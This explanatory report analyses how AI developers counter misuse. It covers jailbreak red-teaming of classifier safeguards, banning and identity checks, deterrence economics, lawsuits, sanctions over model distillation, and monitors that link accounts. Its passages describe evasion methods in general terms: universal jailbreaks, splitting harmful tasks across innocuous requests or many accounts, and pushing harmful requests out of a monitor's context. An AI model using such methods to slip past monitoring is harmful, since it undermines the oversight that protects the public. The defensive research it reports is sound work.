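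Outsiders then spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the new system, making about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, a method that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The older design had 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four, so finding only one may partly reflect luck. Nobody in the paid programme found a method that worked on all eight questions.

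Cunningham and colleagues also report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The classifiers seem to have made universal jailbreaks rare and difficult to develop in the fields they cover, which is useful against amateurs but a weaker guarantee against a skilled team with plenty of time.

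Jailbreaks can also make the model less useful. In one test, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly without a jailbreak, but only 49% and 32.3% with two different jailbreaks. An attacker who gets past the safeguards may therefore receive worse advice than an ordinary user. Because the two jailbreaks lowered the score by different amounts, Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers could look for ones that reduce performance less.

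### Managing without a model that resists every attack

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research from the period of Claude 2 and GPT-4, considers what a developer could do if jailbreaks keep working. Redwood argues that the developer can still prevent a catastrophe if attackers need many answers, because it can miss most of an attacker's requests as long as it catches one in time.

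The essay's main example is biological weapons. The developer would remove advanced biology from its ordinary model and offer a separate model that includes it to users who need it. Those users would have to show identification, such as a passport, and might pay five times the normal price. Several different AI monitors would look for dangerous requests and attempted jailbreaks, and human experts would review the most suspicious exchanges. The developer would permanently ban anyone it caught and refer suspected terrorists to the FBI.

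Redwood Research supposes that an attacker needs 100 answers, and that the monitors catch each dangerous request with a probability of only 5%. The chance of catching the attacker before the end is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Human experts would need to review 0.1% of requests to the biology model. Unreliable monitors can be enough because the developer gets 100 chances to catch the attacker, and identity checks prevent the attacker from starting again after a ban.

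The chance of catching an attacker depends heavily on how many answers they need. If they need only ten, it falls to about 40%. Redwood Research acknowledges that a few exceptionally good answers might be enough, but thinks this unlikely. It estimated that biological misuse would take hundreds of requests, or possibly thousands, but it had older models in mind. A model that does more work per request gives monitors fewer chances to detect misuse.

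The number of attackers also matters. If 200 people tried independently, and each had a 99.4% chance of being caught, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one got through. To limit this risk, Redwood Research proposes requiring the developer to shut the service down or make its monitoring much more reliable if more than three FBI investigations into attempted biological weapons are open at once.

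Cybercrime calls for a different approach because thousands of people already earn a living from hacking, and a model helps them mostly by reducing their labour. Keeping the total number of harmful requests low matters more than preventing every one. Redwood Research suggests that a developer might keep damage below $100 million by holding harmful requests under about 100,000. The developer could estimate the number of harmful requests from its monitoring and introduce identity checks if damage approached $100 million. This is harder to enforce than the biology plan, because hacking help comes from the main model, and many of its users may never have shown identification.

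### How many accounts an attacker needs

A simple model shows how blocking and banning work together. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q and leads to a ban with probability b, whether or not it succeeds. An account lasts 1/b attempts on average, so it produces q/b successes before the developer closes it. An attacker who needs k successes therefore needs about

k × b/q accounts

An attacker who needs 50 useful answers and succeeds on 5% of attempts must make about 1,000 attempts. If 1% of attempts lead to a ban, each account lasts about 100 attempts and yields five useful answers, so the attacker needs about ten accounts. If 20% lead to a ban, each account lasts about five attempts and yields a quarter of a useful answer, so the attacker needs about 200. In this example, better detection of misuse means the attacker needs 20 times as many accounts, even though it blocks no more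 requests.

Stronger safeguards have a similar effect. If the developer keeps the ban rate at 20% and cuts the success rate from 5% to 0.5%, the attacker needs 2,000 accounts. How serious an obstacle this is depends on the attacker. One person cannot pass an identity check 200 times with the same passport, but a commercial copying operation on the scale of Alibaba's could lose 200 accounts and continue.

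The model assumes that attempts are independent and that q and b stay the same. Finding a universal jailbreak changes both rates in the attacker's favour. Suppose the jailbreak works on 90% of attempts and leads to a ban on only 1%. The remaining answers would then take less than one account on average. Because the attacker uses more accounts per answer before finding the jailbreak than after, an average from the search period can make a system look safer than it is.

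Other links between attempts favour the developer. If one ban leads investigators to a shared payment card or proxy server, they can close dozens of accounts together, and the attacker needs more accounts than the formula predicts. If staff use a failed attempt to retrain a classifier, q falls for every later attempt. Ban rates can also differ between accounts. A reseller that mixes an attacker's requests with ordinary traffic may have a much lower ban rate than a new account that asks only about weapons.

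### From test results to an estimate of risk

These formulas need realistic numbers, and Clymer and colleagues propose a way to get them. Their paper presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The case concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help an amateur cause large-scale harm. They define an amateur as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count only people who spend more than two weeks on the attempt.

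The developer pays a red team, people who attack the system on its behalf, to get answers to a realistic set of dangerous requests, and records how long they take. Banning them every time would make the test slow and its results erratic, so the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to get a new one past the identity checks. A separate team measures that time. The UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers worked on the study, says that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical.

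Clymer and colleagues then estimate how much harm the delay prevents. Let a be the number of serious attempts each year and D the damage from a successful one. Let p(t) be the chance of success after a person has spent time t, and f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to spend. The expected yearly damage is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across attackers with different levels of patience. Safeguards lower it by making each stage take longer. In a hypothetical example, a person needs 20 days to get a set of answers from an unguarded model, and safeguards add 100 days. If half of all attackers would persist for 20 days but only 2% would persist for 120, the safeguards reduce the number who get the answers by 96%. The model's uplift is the damage the developer expects with the model minus the damage it would expect if the model did not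 exist.

The same approach can show how quickly a developer has to respond when its safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly became available to every attacker. Because attackers still needed time to complete their projects, the expected damage took three months to exceed the developer's limit. A developer that noticed the problem and fixed it within one month would stay below the limit. If it could not find a fix, it could restrict access to the model.

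Clymer and colleagues chose the numbers in the simulation as an illustration, so the three months are not a finding about any real model. They call the simulation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and admit that some of its assumptions are false, although they say developers can choose cautious values. A one-month response would also come too late if an attacker could cause serious harm within days, and they leave this problem for future work.

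The safety case helps explain how denial and continuous disruption fit together. Safeguards slow attackers down, and the developer uses the extra time to find the attackers and repair weaknesses, so neither the safeguards nor the disruption has to be perfect. But the developer has to keep testing after release, because thousands of users may find a weakness that a small red team missed.

### The objection from sophisticated attackers

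Rescorla argues that it is "not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users". He considers safeguards on hosted models modestly effective and describes a continuing arms race between those who build safeguards and those who break them. He doubts that jailbreaking will become hard soon, if ever.

His claim is compatible with much of the evidence for denial on hosted models. Clymer and colleagues consider amateurs with limited money, and Redwood Research mainly considers small groups without top experts. Anthropic's classifiers held up well against paid outsiders, but experts with better tools broke one version. A developer can reasonably expect to stop most amateurs in a few dangerous fields and to delay skilled teams. It has much less reason to expect this in fraud, propaganda and hacking, where harmful requests often look like ordinary work.

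Rescorla's stronger argument is that open-weight models without refusal training are already widely available, and he expects well-funded attackers to use them even if they lack expertise in AI. At worst, they would need their own computers and get slightly worse results than the best hosted models provide. A developer also cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so a safeguard that seems adequate at release may fail years later. Redwood Research accepts that its own plan does nothing about open models.

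This limits what any company can achieve by denial. A refusal from Claude or ChatGPT prevents harm only if the attacker cannot get equally good help elsewhere. Refusing to write an ordinary phishing email may achieve very little. Refusals matter more for capabilities that only the leading hosted models have. Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models, which include the strongest open ones, have historically been about six months to a year behind, though some recent ones are competitive on certain tasks.

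For those capabilities, safeguards can delay misuse even if they cannot prevent it permanently. In the meantime, defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws in important software, which would reduce the damage when attackers obtain similar tools. Illicit distillation could shorten the delay if it helps open models catch up. Rescorla concludes that governments should focus on the consequences of misuse, since some attackers will have capable models whatever the leading companies do.

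## The case for acting mainly after incidents

Rescorla's conclusion supports punishment after incidents. A developer could put less effort into monitoring all users and rely more on investigators and courts to pursue people who cause harm. It would still refuse plainly dangerous requests but would rarely investigate or ban anyone on suspicion.

### Harm as evidence

Actual harm is clearer evidence of misuse than a suspicious request. A question about how a virus evades immunity may come from someone designing a vaccine, but when a hospital finds its files encrypted and a ransom note on the screen, a crime has clearly taken place.

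In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argues that the less the authorities know about the danger of an act, compared with the person doing it, the stronger the case for stepping in later. If officials don't know how likely anyone is to step on an exposed live wire, they cannot set a sensible penalty for leaving it there, but they can impose one if someone is injured. AI developers often face the same problem, because a user knows what an answer is for and the developer has to guess.

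Waiting also leaves fewer cases to examine. Shavell (2012) uses a simplified model to show that a rule triggered only by harm costs less to enforce than regulation, and that investigators can therefore examine each case more closely. Suppose 10,000 users do something suspicious in a year and 100 of them go on to cause harm. Checking all 10,000 at $50 each would cost $500,000. Investigators who waited could spend $2,000 on each of the 100 harmful cases, 40 times as much per case, and the total would be only $200,000. The other 9,900 users would also keep their accounts and their privacy.

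When punishment follows an incident, a court tests the facts, and the accused can respond and may be acquitted. A developer that bans someone acts as both investigator and judge, usually on evidence that nobody else sees.

Careful fact-finding also makes threats more effective. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of law enforcement, explain that punishing innocent people weakens deterrence, just as letting guilty people go does. Let e₁ be the chance that a guilty person escapes punishment after coming under investigation, and e₂ the chance that an innocent person under investigation receives it. With p as the chance of coming under investigation and F as the penalty, breaking the rules adds only

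p × (1 − e₁ − e₂) × F

to the penalty a person expects. If e₁ is 20% and e₂ is 10%, the threat is 30% weaker than it would be without mistakes. People who expect to lose their accounts whatever they do have less reason to behave.

Penalties that rise with the harm also give offenders a reason to stop early, which economists call marginal deterrence. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, if kidnapping and murder carry the same sentence, the law gives a kidnapper no extra reason to spare the victim. Courts can punish a worse offence more severely, but a developer's heaviest penalty is usually a permanent ban, so a user who expects one for a small breach risks little more from the developer by attempting something worse.

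### How large the penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker published the founding article of this field in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that article, asks how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders it should let go unpunished. He assumes that offenders compare costs and benefits, as other people do, and looks for the policy that minimises society's total loss:

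L = D + C + b × p × F × O

D is the damage from crime, minus what offenders gain from it. C is the cost of catching and convicting people, p is now the chance that an offence leads to conviction, and O is the number of offences. The last term is the cost of punishment. For a fine, b is about zero, because someone else receives what the offender loses. For prison, b is above one, because the prisoner suffers and taxpayers also pay for guards and buildings. In this model, some offences are worth tolerating because preventing them would cost more than it saved.

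Raising the chance of catching offenders takes more police and judges, while raising a fine costs very little. If offenders care only about the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few extremely heavily. Becker thinks this helps explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of capture. The same policy would also seem to suit AI misuse, since it could deter offenders with little surveillance.

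Polinsky and Shavell give the standard formula for a fine, which is the harm divided by the chance that the offender pays. If a scam does $20,000 of harm and one scammer in four pays, the fine should be $80,000, so that scammers pay an average of $20,000 per scam.

To discourage a particular attacker, the penalty has to outweigh the attacker's expected profit. Rearranging the rule for when an attacker will try gives

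F > (s × B − c) / p

The hacking group in the earlier example expected a gain of $50,000 from an attempt costing $10,000, which leaves $40,000 for the threat of punishment to cancel out. The penalty needed depends on p:

| Chance of punishment | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | $80,000 |
| 8% | $500,000 |
| 2% | $2 million |
| 0.3% | $13.3 million |
| 0.01% | $400 million |

The chance of punishment can easily be as low as 0.3%, because several steps must all succeed. Suppose someone notices 30% of operations, investigators identify the culprit in 20% of those, police can arrest 10% of the people identified, and courts convict half of those arrested. Multiplying these rates gives 0.3%. Even if better attribution identified 80% of culprits instead of 20%, the penalty would still have to exceed $3.3 million to deter the crime. A group with $200,000 could not pay that, and no fine would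 deter it unless the chance of punishment reached 20%.

Repeated offending makes a conviction more likely. If each operation has a 0.3% chance of leading to a conviction, a group that carries out 200 has about a 45% chance of at least one, and a prosecutor may then be able to charge it with many of the others. This calculation assumes that the chance of conviction for each operation is independent of the rest. If the group lives in a country that will not arrest it, carrying out more operations does not raise its risk.

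### Certainty and severity

In Becker's model, a higher chance of punishment can make up for a lighter punishment, and the reverse, at least for offenders who are indifferent to risk. Becker also reports a common belief among judges that the chance matters more, and says early studies of American crime generally agreed. Later research supports this view. In *Deterrence*, the Carnegie Mellon criminologist Nagin restates the conclusion of his 2013 review that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment.

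He relies on a handful of studies that he considers convincing. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. They were arrested at a rate about 20% lower than a comparable group with one such conviction, but the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on gun killings. In Florida, young people did not commit noticeably fewer crimes on turning 18, when they became subject to adult punishment.

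A randomised trial found that people paid overdue court fines when they faced an imminent threat of even a short time in jail, an effect the researchers called "the miracle of the cells". Nagin points out that the certainty of being caught did not produce this effect alone, because being caught has to lead to something unpleasant.

The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US government summary of Nagin's review, adds that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. A law that doubles the sentence for AI-assisted fraud may therefore not deter a fraudster who has never heard of it. The summary also reports no evidence that a higher chance of conviction, as distinct from a higher chance of being caught, increases deterrence.

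Nagin's findings count against relying on rare, heavy penalties and support quick, visible detection, which is closer to continuous disruption. But they don't show that account bans deter people, because a ban can be nearly certain and still barely set back a well-supplied group. Most of Nagin's evidence also concerns ordinary crime in the United States. A company with lawyers and accountants may respond more to the size of a penalty than a car thief does.

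### When the law should step in

Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, sorts methods of enforcement by the type of penalty, who takes action and when. His 2003 chapter follows the same outline and describes three stages at which the authorities can act. They can prevent an act, for example by fencing in a reservoir so that nobody can pollute it. They can penalise an act whether or not it does harm, as when they punish someone who shoots at another person and misses. Or they can wait until harm occurs and penalise that.

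Refusing a request for AI misuse prevents an act. Banning a user for asking how to make a nerve agent penalises the request, and prosecuting a poisoner penalises the harm. Shavell notes that real cases can combine these approaches, since one act may give the authorities grounds to prevent another. A ban can do this by penalising one request and preventing the next.

A penalty for an act can be much smaller than a penalty for the harm it causes and still deter people. In Shavell's example, an act benefits someone by $50 and has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. A penalty that applies only after harm has to be at least $500 to cancel the benefit, because the person faces it only one time in ten. Someone with less than $500 cannot pay that much, so the penalty would not deter them. A $100 penalty imposed every time someone commits the act would deter anyone with $50 to lose. This is a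 reason to act before harm occurs when offenders have little money.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984), Shavell argues that the choice between liability for harm and safety rules set in advance depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. Liability suits most everyday accidents, while serious hazards to health and the environment call for rules in advance.

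Developers often know too little about a user's purpose to judge AI misuse in advance, as with the virologist, and this favours waiting. But the people responsible may be unable to pay for the harm or may be hard to identify, which usually favours acting earlier. A teenager who writes ransomware cannot compensate a hospital, and the hospital may never learn the teenager's name. Polinsky and Shavell add that private lawsuits work well when victims know who harmed them, and that society otherwise has to rely on public investigators. When someone misuses a hosted model, the best evidence may be in the developer's records. If the developer kept none, for example under zero data retention, both punishment and disruption would be harder.

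Shavell's last consideration is administrative cost. He calls it absurdly expensive to put a police officer in every car to prevent bad driving. A classifier that monitors a hosted model is somewhat like that officer, but Anthropic's newer design can check every exchange for a small fraction of what its earlier one cost. The argument for waiting is therefore weaker for hosted models than for most activities, although human investigation remains expensive.

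The case for waiting is weakest when the harm is enormous or irreversible. If an attack would do $10 billion of damage and the attacker had a 50% chance of being caught, the standard formula would require a fine of $20 billion. Nobody planning such an attack could pay it, and a person willing to die in the attack has little to fear from prison. The harm would also provide excellent evidence, but too late to help the victims. Criminal law deals with part of this problem by punishing attempts, but only when someone notices them.

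### Lawsuits and prosecutions

Some people who misuse AI do face legal action. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia over a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft alleged that members used customers' stolen login details to enter AI services, including its own Azure OpenAI Service, then altered the services and sold access, with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. By February 2025 the company had named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and was preparing to refer people to criminal investigators.

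The lawsuit threatened the group with a penalty and also disrupted it, because the seizure took away a tool the group needed. The seizure also helped with attribution, as suspected members wrote to Microsoft afterwards blaming one another. Collecting damages would be harder, particularly from a defendant in Iran.

Criminal courts have also punished AI-assisted offences. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a 25-year-old man a suspended three-year sentence for making malware with the help of generative AI. Japanese law makes it a crime to create a computer virus without good reason, so prosecutors did not need to wait until the malware harmed someone.

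In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. In June 2025, a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. Supporters of punishment after incidents can cite the acquittal as a sign that courts test the charges. It also shows that prosecutors may fail to win a conviction even when the incident is public and the culprit is known.

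### Penalties for copying models

The US government has begun to consider penalties for illicit distillation. On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), which attributes industrial-scale copying campaigns mainly to organisations in China. According to IAPS, the administration promised to share information about attackers with companies, develop good practice for detecting and resisting them, and explore ways to hold them accountable. The memorandum does not specify which penalties the government would use or how it would enforce them.

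The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 is more specific. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to none after a session on 22 April. It was still a proposal in early June, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The Commerce Department would identify foreign organisations that copy American models, along with resellers that use fraudulent accounts to help people evade regional restrictions. A committee of officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organisations. The president could also block them from the American financial system, and the department would publish a list of attackers.

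The bill would penalize the copying itself. Shavell's reasoning suggests that this makes sense because the harm is hard to measure. CNAS explains that measuring it directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied answers, using data that outsiders do not have. The training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Advocates of penalties argue that blocking accounts leaves the attackers' incentives almost unchanged. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes copying as having a high expected benefit and almost no expected penalty, and calls companies' own defences triage. It recommends that the US government first add DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax to the Entity List, then cut off their access to American cloud computing and sanction individual executives, engineers and proxy operators.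 The government would freeze out the laboratories themselves only if the copying continued. Each step would come with conditions for lifting it, because the aim is to change what the laboratories do.

Support for deterrence extends beyond distillation. In *AI Security Priorities*, industry leaders, officials and experts ranked the paper's proposed national deterrence strategy first in importance.

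A laboratory may still accept sanctions as a business expense. Suppose copying saves it $50 million, while being on the Entity List costs it $15 million in more expensive chips and legal work. It still gains $35 million, so it keeps copying. If it also faces a 20% chance of further sanctions that would cost it $200 million, its expected cost rises to $55 million, which is more than it saves. Whether this deters the laboratory depends on whether it believes the risk is that high and on how cheaply it can avoid the sanctions.

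Restrictions have been fairly easy to avoid so far. Just Security cites findings by Kharon, a risk intelligence company, that listed Chinese technology firms set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. A US rule extending restrictions to firms at least half owned by a listed company would have closed this gap, but the government suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. Chinese laboratories have also obtained advanced computing power through smuggled chips and data centres in other countries. IAPS wants export policy to account for distillation, including through rented access to chips outside China.

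The United States put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but its employees later tried to copy Claude. The listing was not a penalty for distillation, so the case does not show that such a penalty would fail. It does illustrate the problem of marginal deterrence. The threat of listing is less of a deterrent to a firm already on the list, and only a threat of something worse could restrain it.

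Prosecution would also be difficult. Just Security suggests that copying through fraudulent accounts might break American laws on unauthorised computer access or trade secrets, but accepts that charges against people in China would be hard to enforce. It also says the law is unsettled on whether a model's answers count as trade secrets. IAPS wants Congress to remove that doubt by treating distillation attacks as trade secret theft in the bill, which would allow sanctions under a 2022 law on intellectual property. Sanctions could also provoke retaliation in an already tense trade relationship.

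### Making the developer pay

Developer liability also applies after harm, but a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic is easier to penalize than a person who misuses its model, because it has a known address, substantial assets and detailed knowledge of its own systems. The threat of liability may also lead developers to monitor users more closely.

Suppose misuse of a model does $2 million of harm to other people each year, and a $500,000 monitoring programme would prevent 60% of it. A developer that pays for none of the harm saves money by not running the programme. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, the programme would save it $1.2 million in damages, which is $700,000 more than the programme costs. A penalty imposed only after incidents would then give the developer a commercial reason to disrupt misuse continuously.

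The effect of liability depends on its kind. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm however careful it was, while under a fault-based rule it pays only if it took too little care. Polinsky and Shavell note that strict liability requires a court only to measure the harm, while a fault-based rule also requires it to decide what proper care would have been. For AI, a court could have to judge whether a developer should have spotted a new jailbreak within a day or a month. Strict liability also builds expected harm into the price of a product, which discourages use that isn't worth the risk.

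Polinsky and Shavell report that under fault-based liability, people may take excessive precautions because courts might wrongly find them at fault. A developer might refuse to answer useful medical questions or keep more of its customers' conversations than it needs, since a lawsuit over one missed attacker could cost it more than annoying thousands of honest users.

Either rule raises a hard question of causation. A scammer might have written the same messages with an open-weight model, in which case the developer's model made little difference. American courts have also traditionally hesitated to hold a seller responsible for a customer's deliberate crime. If liability depended on what a developer knew, the developer might have a reason to know less and keep fewer records. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot monitor private use, so liability would mainly affect whether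 it publishes them.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that liability gives too weak an incentive when the responsible party might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay in full, while regulation is limited by how little the regulator knows about the risk. It concludes that using both is generally better than relying on either. Even a rich company could not pay for the harm from a pandemic, so a government could require tested safeguards before a company releases a model that could help with biological weapons. Liability could then encourage further care against fraud and other harms that a company can afford to compensate.

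## Can monitoring find misuse before the harm is done?

Continuous disruption depends on finding misuse while it can still be stopped. This is hard because attackers can split harmful work into parts that look ordinary. Misuse is also so rare that even an accurate monitor produces far more false alarms than true ones.

### Levels of detection

The simplest monitor checks one request at a time, sometimes together with the model's answer. It can act at once, needs no stored records, and catches people who ask openly for malware or a nerve agent. But it does not check the user's earlier requests, so it misses harm that depends on a combination of requests.

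In January 2025, a bomber blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, leaving one person dead and seven injured. The bomber had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) use the case in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* to show that people planning harm may never ask for help with it directly. A developer who saw only the question about fireworks would have little reason to suspect an attack.

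Hacking can be split into separate requests just as easily. Someone planning to steal data from a company's network might ask for a program that lists the computers on it, a script that checks whether passwords work, and a tool that compresses files and uploads them. System administrators need all three. The harm comes from combining the answers, so a monitor that blocked each request would also block the administrators.

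A monitor that reads the whole conversation can detect a gradual move from harmless questions to harmful ones. It can also detect repeated attempts to get around a refusal, which *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes among the threats operators should monitor. But a user can evade this kind of monitor by starting a new conversation.

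Account-level monitoring links a user's separate conversations to each other and to payment and login records. It works less well when one person has several accounts, many people share one, or someone uses an account that belongs to somebody else. Anthropic describes criminals, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole a company's AI access key and used that company's account for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

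A developer can find a task that someone has split among several accounts only by linking those accounts. It can look for shared account details or similar requests, but similar requests are weaker evidence. As *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out, they could come from one group pooling its answers or from several unconnected people.

### Why most alarms are false

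Suppose a developer handles 10 million conversations a day, and 10 of them are malicious. Suppose also that its monitor catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day, the monitor would catch about 10 malicious conversations and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

If π is the share of conversations that are malicious, r the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

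π × r / (π × r + (1 − π) × f)

When malicious conversations are a tiny share of the total (π), the false-positive rate (f) matters much more than the detection rate (r). Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would catch one more malicious conversation every ten days, while halving the false-positive rate would remove 5,000 false alarms every day.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common misuse is. If 1,000 of the 10 million conversations were malicious, the same monitor would catch 990 of them, and about 9% of its alarms would be real. Misuse is usually much more common in experiments than in real traffic, so a monitor's alarms look more trustworthy in a test than they would in deployment.

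A second review can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 99% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. Investigators could look closely at 110 conversations a day, though an attacker may continue the attack in the meantime.

This result holds only if the second review makes its mistakes independently of the first. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 false alarms come from security professionals whose legitimate work reads exactly like hacking. A second reviewer who sees the same text may get all 1,000 wrong. If the reviewer also gets 1% of the other 9,000 wrong, 1,090 false alarms remain instead of 100. The second review is more useful if it draws on different evidence, such as payment records or the user's other conversations.

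Weak signs also become useful when combined. In this example, the odds that a given conversation is malicious start at about one to a million. Suppose each sign is ten times as common in misuse as in ordinary use. One sign improves the odds only to about one to 100,000, but six independent signs bring them to about even. If the six signs appear in six accounts and nobody links them, each account still looks almost certainly innocent. Signs that tend to occur together, such as a foreign payment card and a foreign login, add less than this calculation suggests.

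### Divided tasks within one account

In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains by dividing a task, and whether a developer could detect it from the account's history. To get questions that weak models could not answer and well-guarded models would refuse, they had a language model rewrite existing biology questions to make them harder and more harmful. Of 4,800 candidates, they kept the 50 on which several capable models agreed on the answer, Claude refused to help, and weak models usually failed.

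The researchers had a weak model split each question into harmless-looking parts, ask a stronger model about each part, and combine the answers. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the questions correctly, mainly because it refused to answer. The score rose to 18.7% with the best jailbreak and to 50.6% when the questions were split. The gain was smaller on models that refused less, since an attacker could simply ask them directly. The questions were multiple-choice, so the scores measure access to knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack.

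Brown and colleagues then measured detection by AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful request as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, a widely used open classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on divided tasks. After the researchers trained it on examples of the attacks it would face, it reached 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on divided tasks.

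They first tried to use an account's history by giving a classifier the user's most recent requests. This worked when about half the requests were harmful, but an attacker could push the harmful ones out of the classifier's input by asking enough harmless questions. They then kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each account, however old, and had a language model judge them together. With a larger Llama model as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 on single requests to 0.86 on accounts. With the smaller Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the history helped mainly when the judge was capable enough to use it.

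Mixing in harmless requests still considerably increased the number of false alarms. The method also assumes that the developer can trace all of an attacker's requests to one account. Brown and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could switch between accounts, but point out that each new account costs something and that the switching may look unusual.

### Linking evidence across accounts

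Davis Brown also led the most detailed experiment on attackers with many accounts, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). The team first built an attack to test their monitor against. A freely available model received a hacking exercise and gave small jobs, described as ordinary engineering, to separate copies of GPT-5.2. No copy received the whole task. This supervising model solved none of the difficult exercises alone, but solved between 36.7% and 40% with help from the copies.

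An ordinary monitor, which judges one conversation at a time, caught attacks that divided the work across accounts only about 20% of the time. At a similar false-positive rate, it caught nearly every attack that divided the work within a single conversation. Attacks across accounts could also take more than twice as many steps before detection, which often let them complete essentially the whole break-in.

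The new monitor begins in the same way as an ordinary one, by giving each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. It then turns the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It compares this with the centres of existing clusters, which are groups of similar requests from all users. If e is the new embedding and cⱼ is the centre of cluster j, the monitor looks for the cluster with the largest value of

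e · cⱼ

which measures how similar the two are. If even the best match falls below a set threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Each cluster keeps a list of suspicious requests, with duplicates removed.

Most requests get no further checks. The monitor uses a second language model only if the new request is highly suspicious but not bad enough to refuse, or if its cluster contains enough suspicious requests from other sessions. The second model then reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it. Its instructions give a pattern across several sessions more weight than repetition within one.

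Suppose the monitor refuses any request that scores above 0.9, and reviews a cluster when its five highest scores add up to more than 2. Five accounts in the same cluster each send one request that scores 0.45. None of the requests comes close to being refused, but their scores add up to 2.25, which triggers a review.

Clusters also keep the monitor fast. If it had stored a million requests in 5,000 clusters, it would compare each new request with 5,000 centres instead of a million texts. In the experiment, response times stayed close to those of an ordinary monitor for about 99% of requests, and the rest had to wait for the second model.

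For the main test, Brown and colleagues hid 50 attack tasks in records of harmless work by AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out a series of steps. They used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one and repeated the test five times with different harmless records. Both monitors used the language model GPT-4.1 mini.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
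|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linking accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linking accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100, more sensitive setting | Ordinary | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100, more sensitive setting | Linking accounts | 85% | 4.30% |

A monitor that linked accounts caught more attacks with the same number of false alarms, or the same number of attacks with about half the false alarms. It also caught them sooner. At the more sensitive setting, the delay by the researchers' measure was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for an ordinary monitor that caught 68.3% of attacks. The researchers report that the new monitor flagged attacks before the most harmful stages.

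In these figures, an attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests. A real attacker could reword that request or try it from another account, so the developer would also have to find and ban the accounts involved. The researchers also treated every hacking exercise as forbidden, which they do not recommend as a real policy because security professionals use such exercises for training.

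The false-positive rate is a bigger obstacle. At 1.47%, a service would refuse something in 147,000 of every 10 million harmless conversations. Attacks made up about 1% of the test traffic at the larger scale, compared with one conversation in a million in the earlier example. Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and they did not test an attack rate close to one in a million. The experiment is good evidence that linking accounts improves detection, but a developer could not let this monitor refuse requests by itself at these settings.

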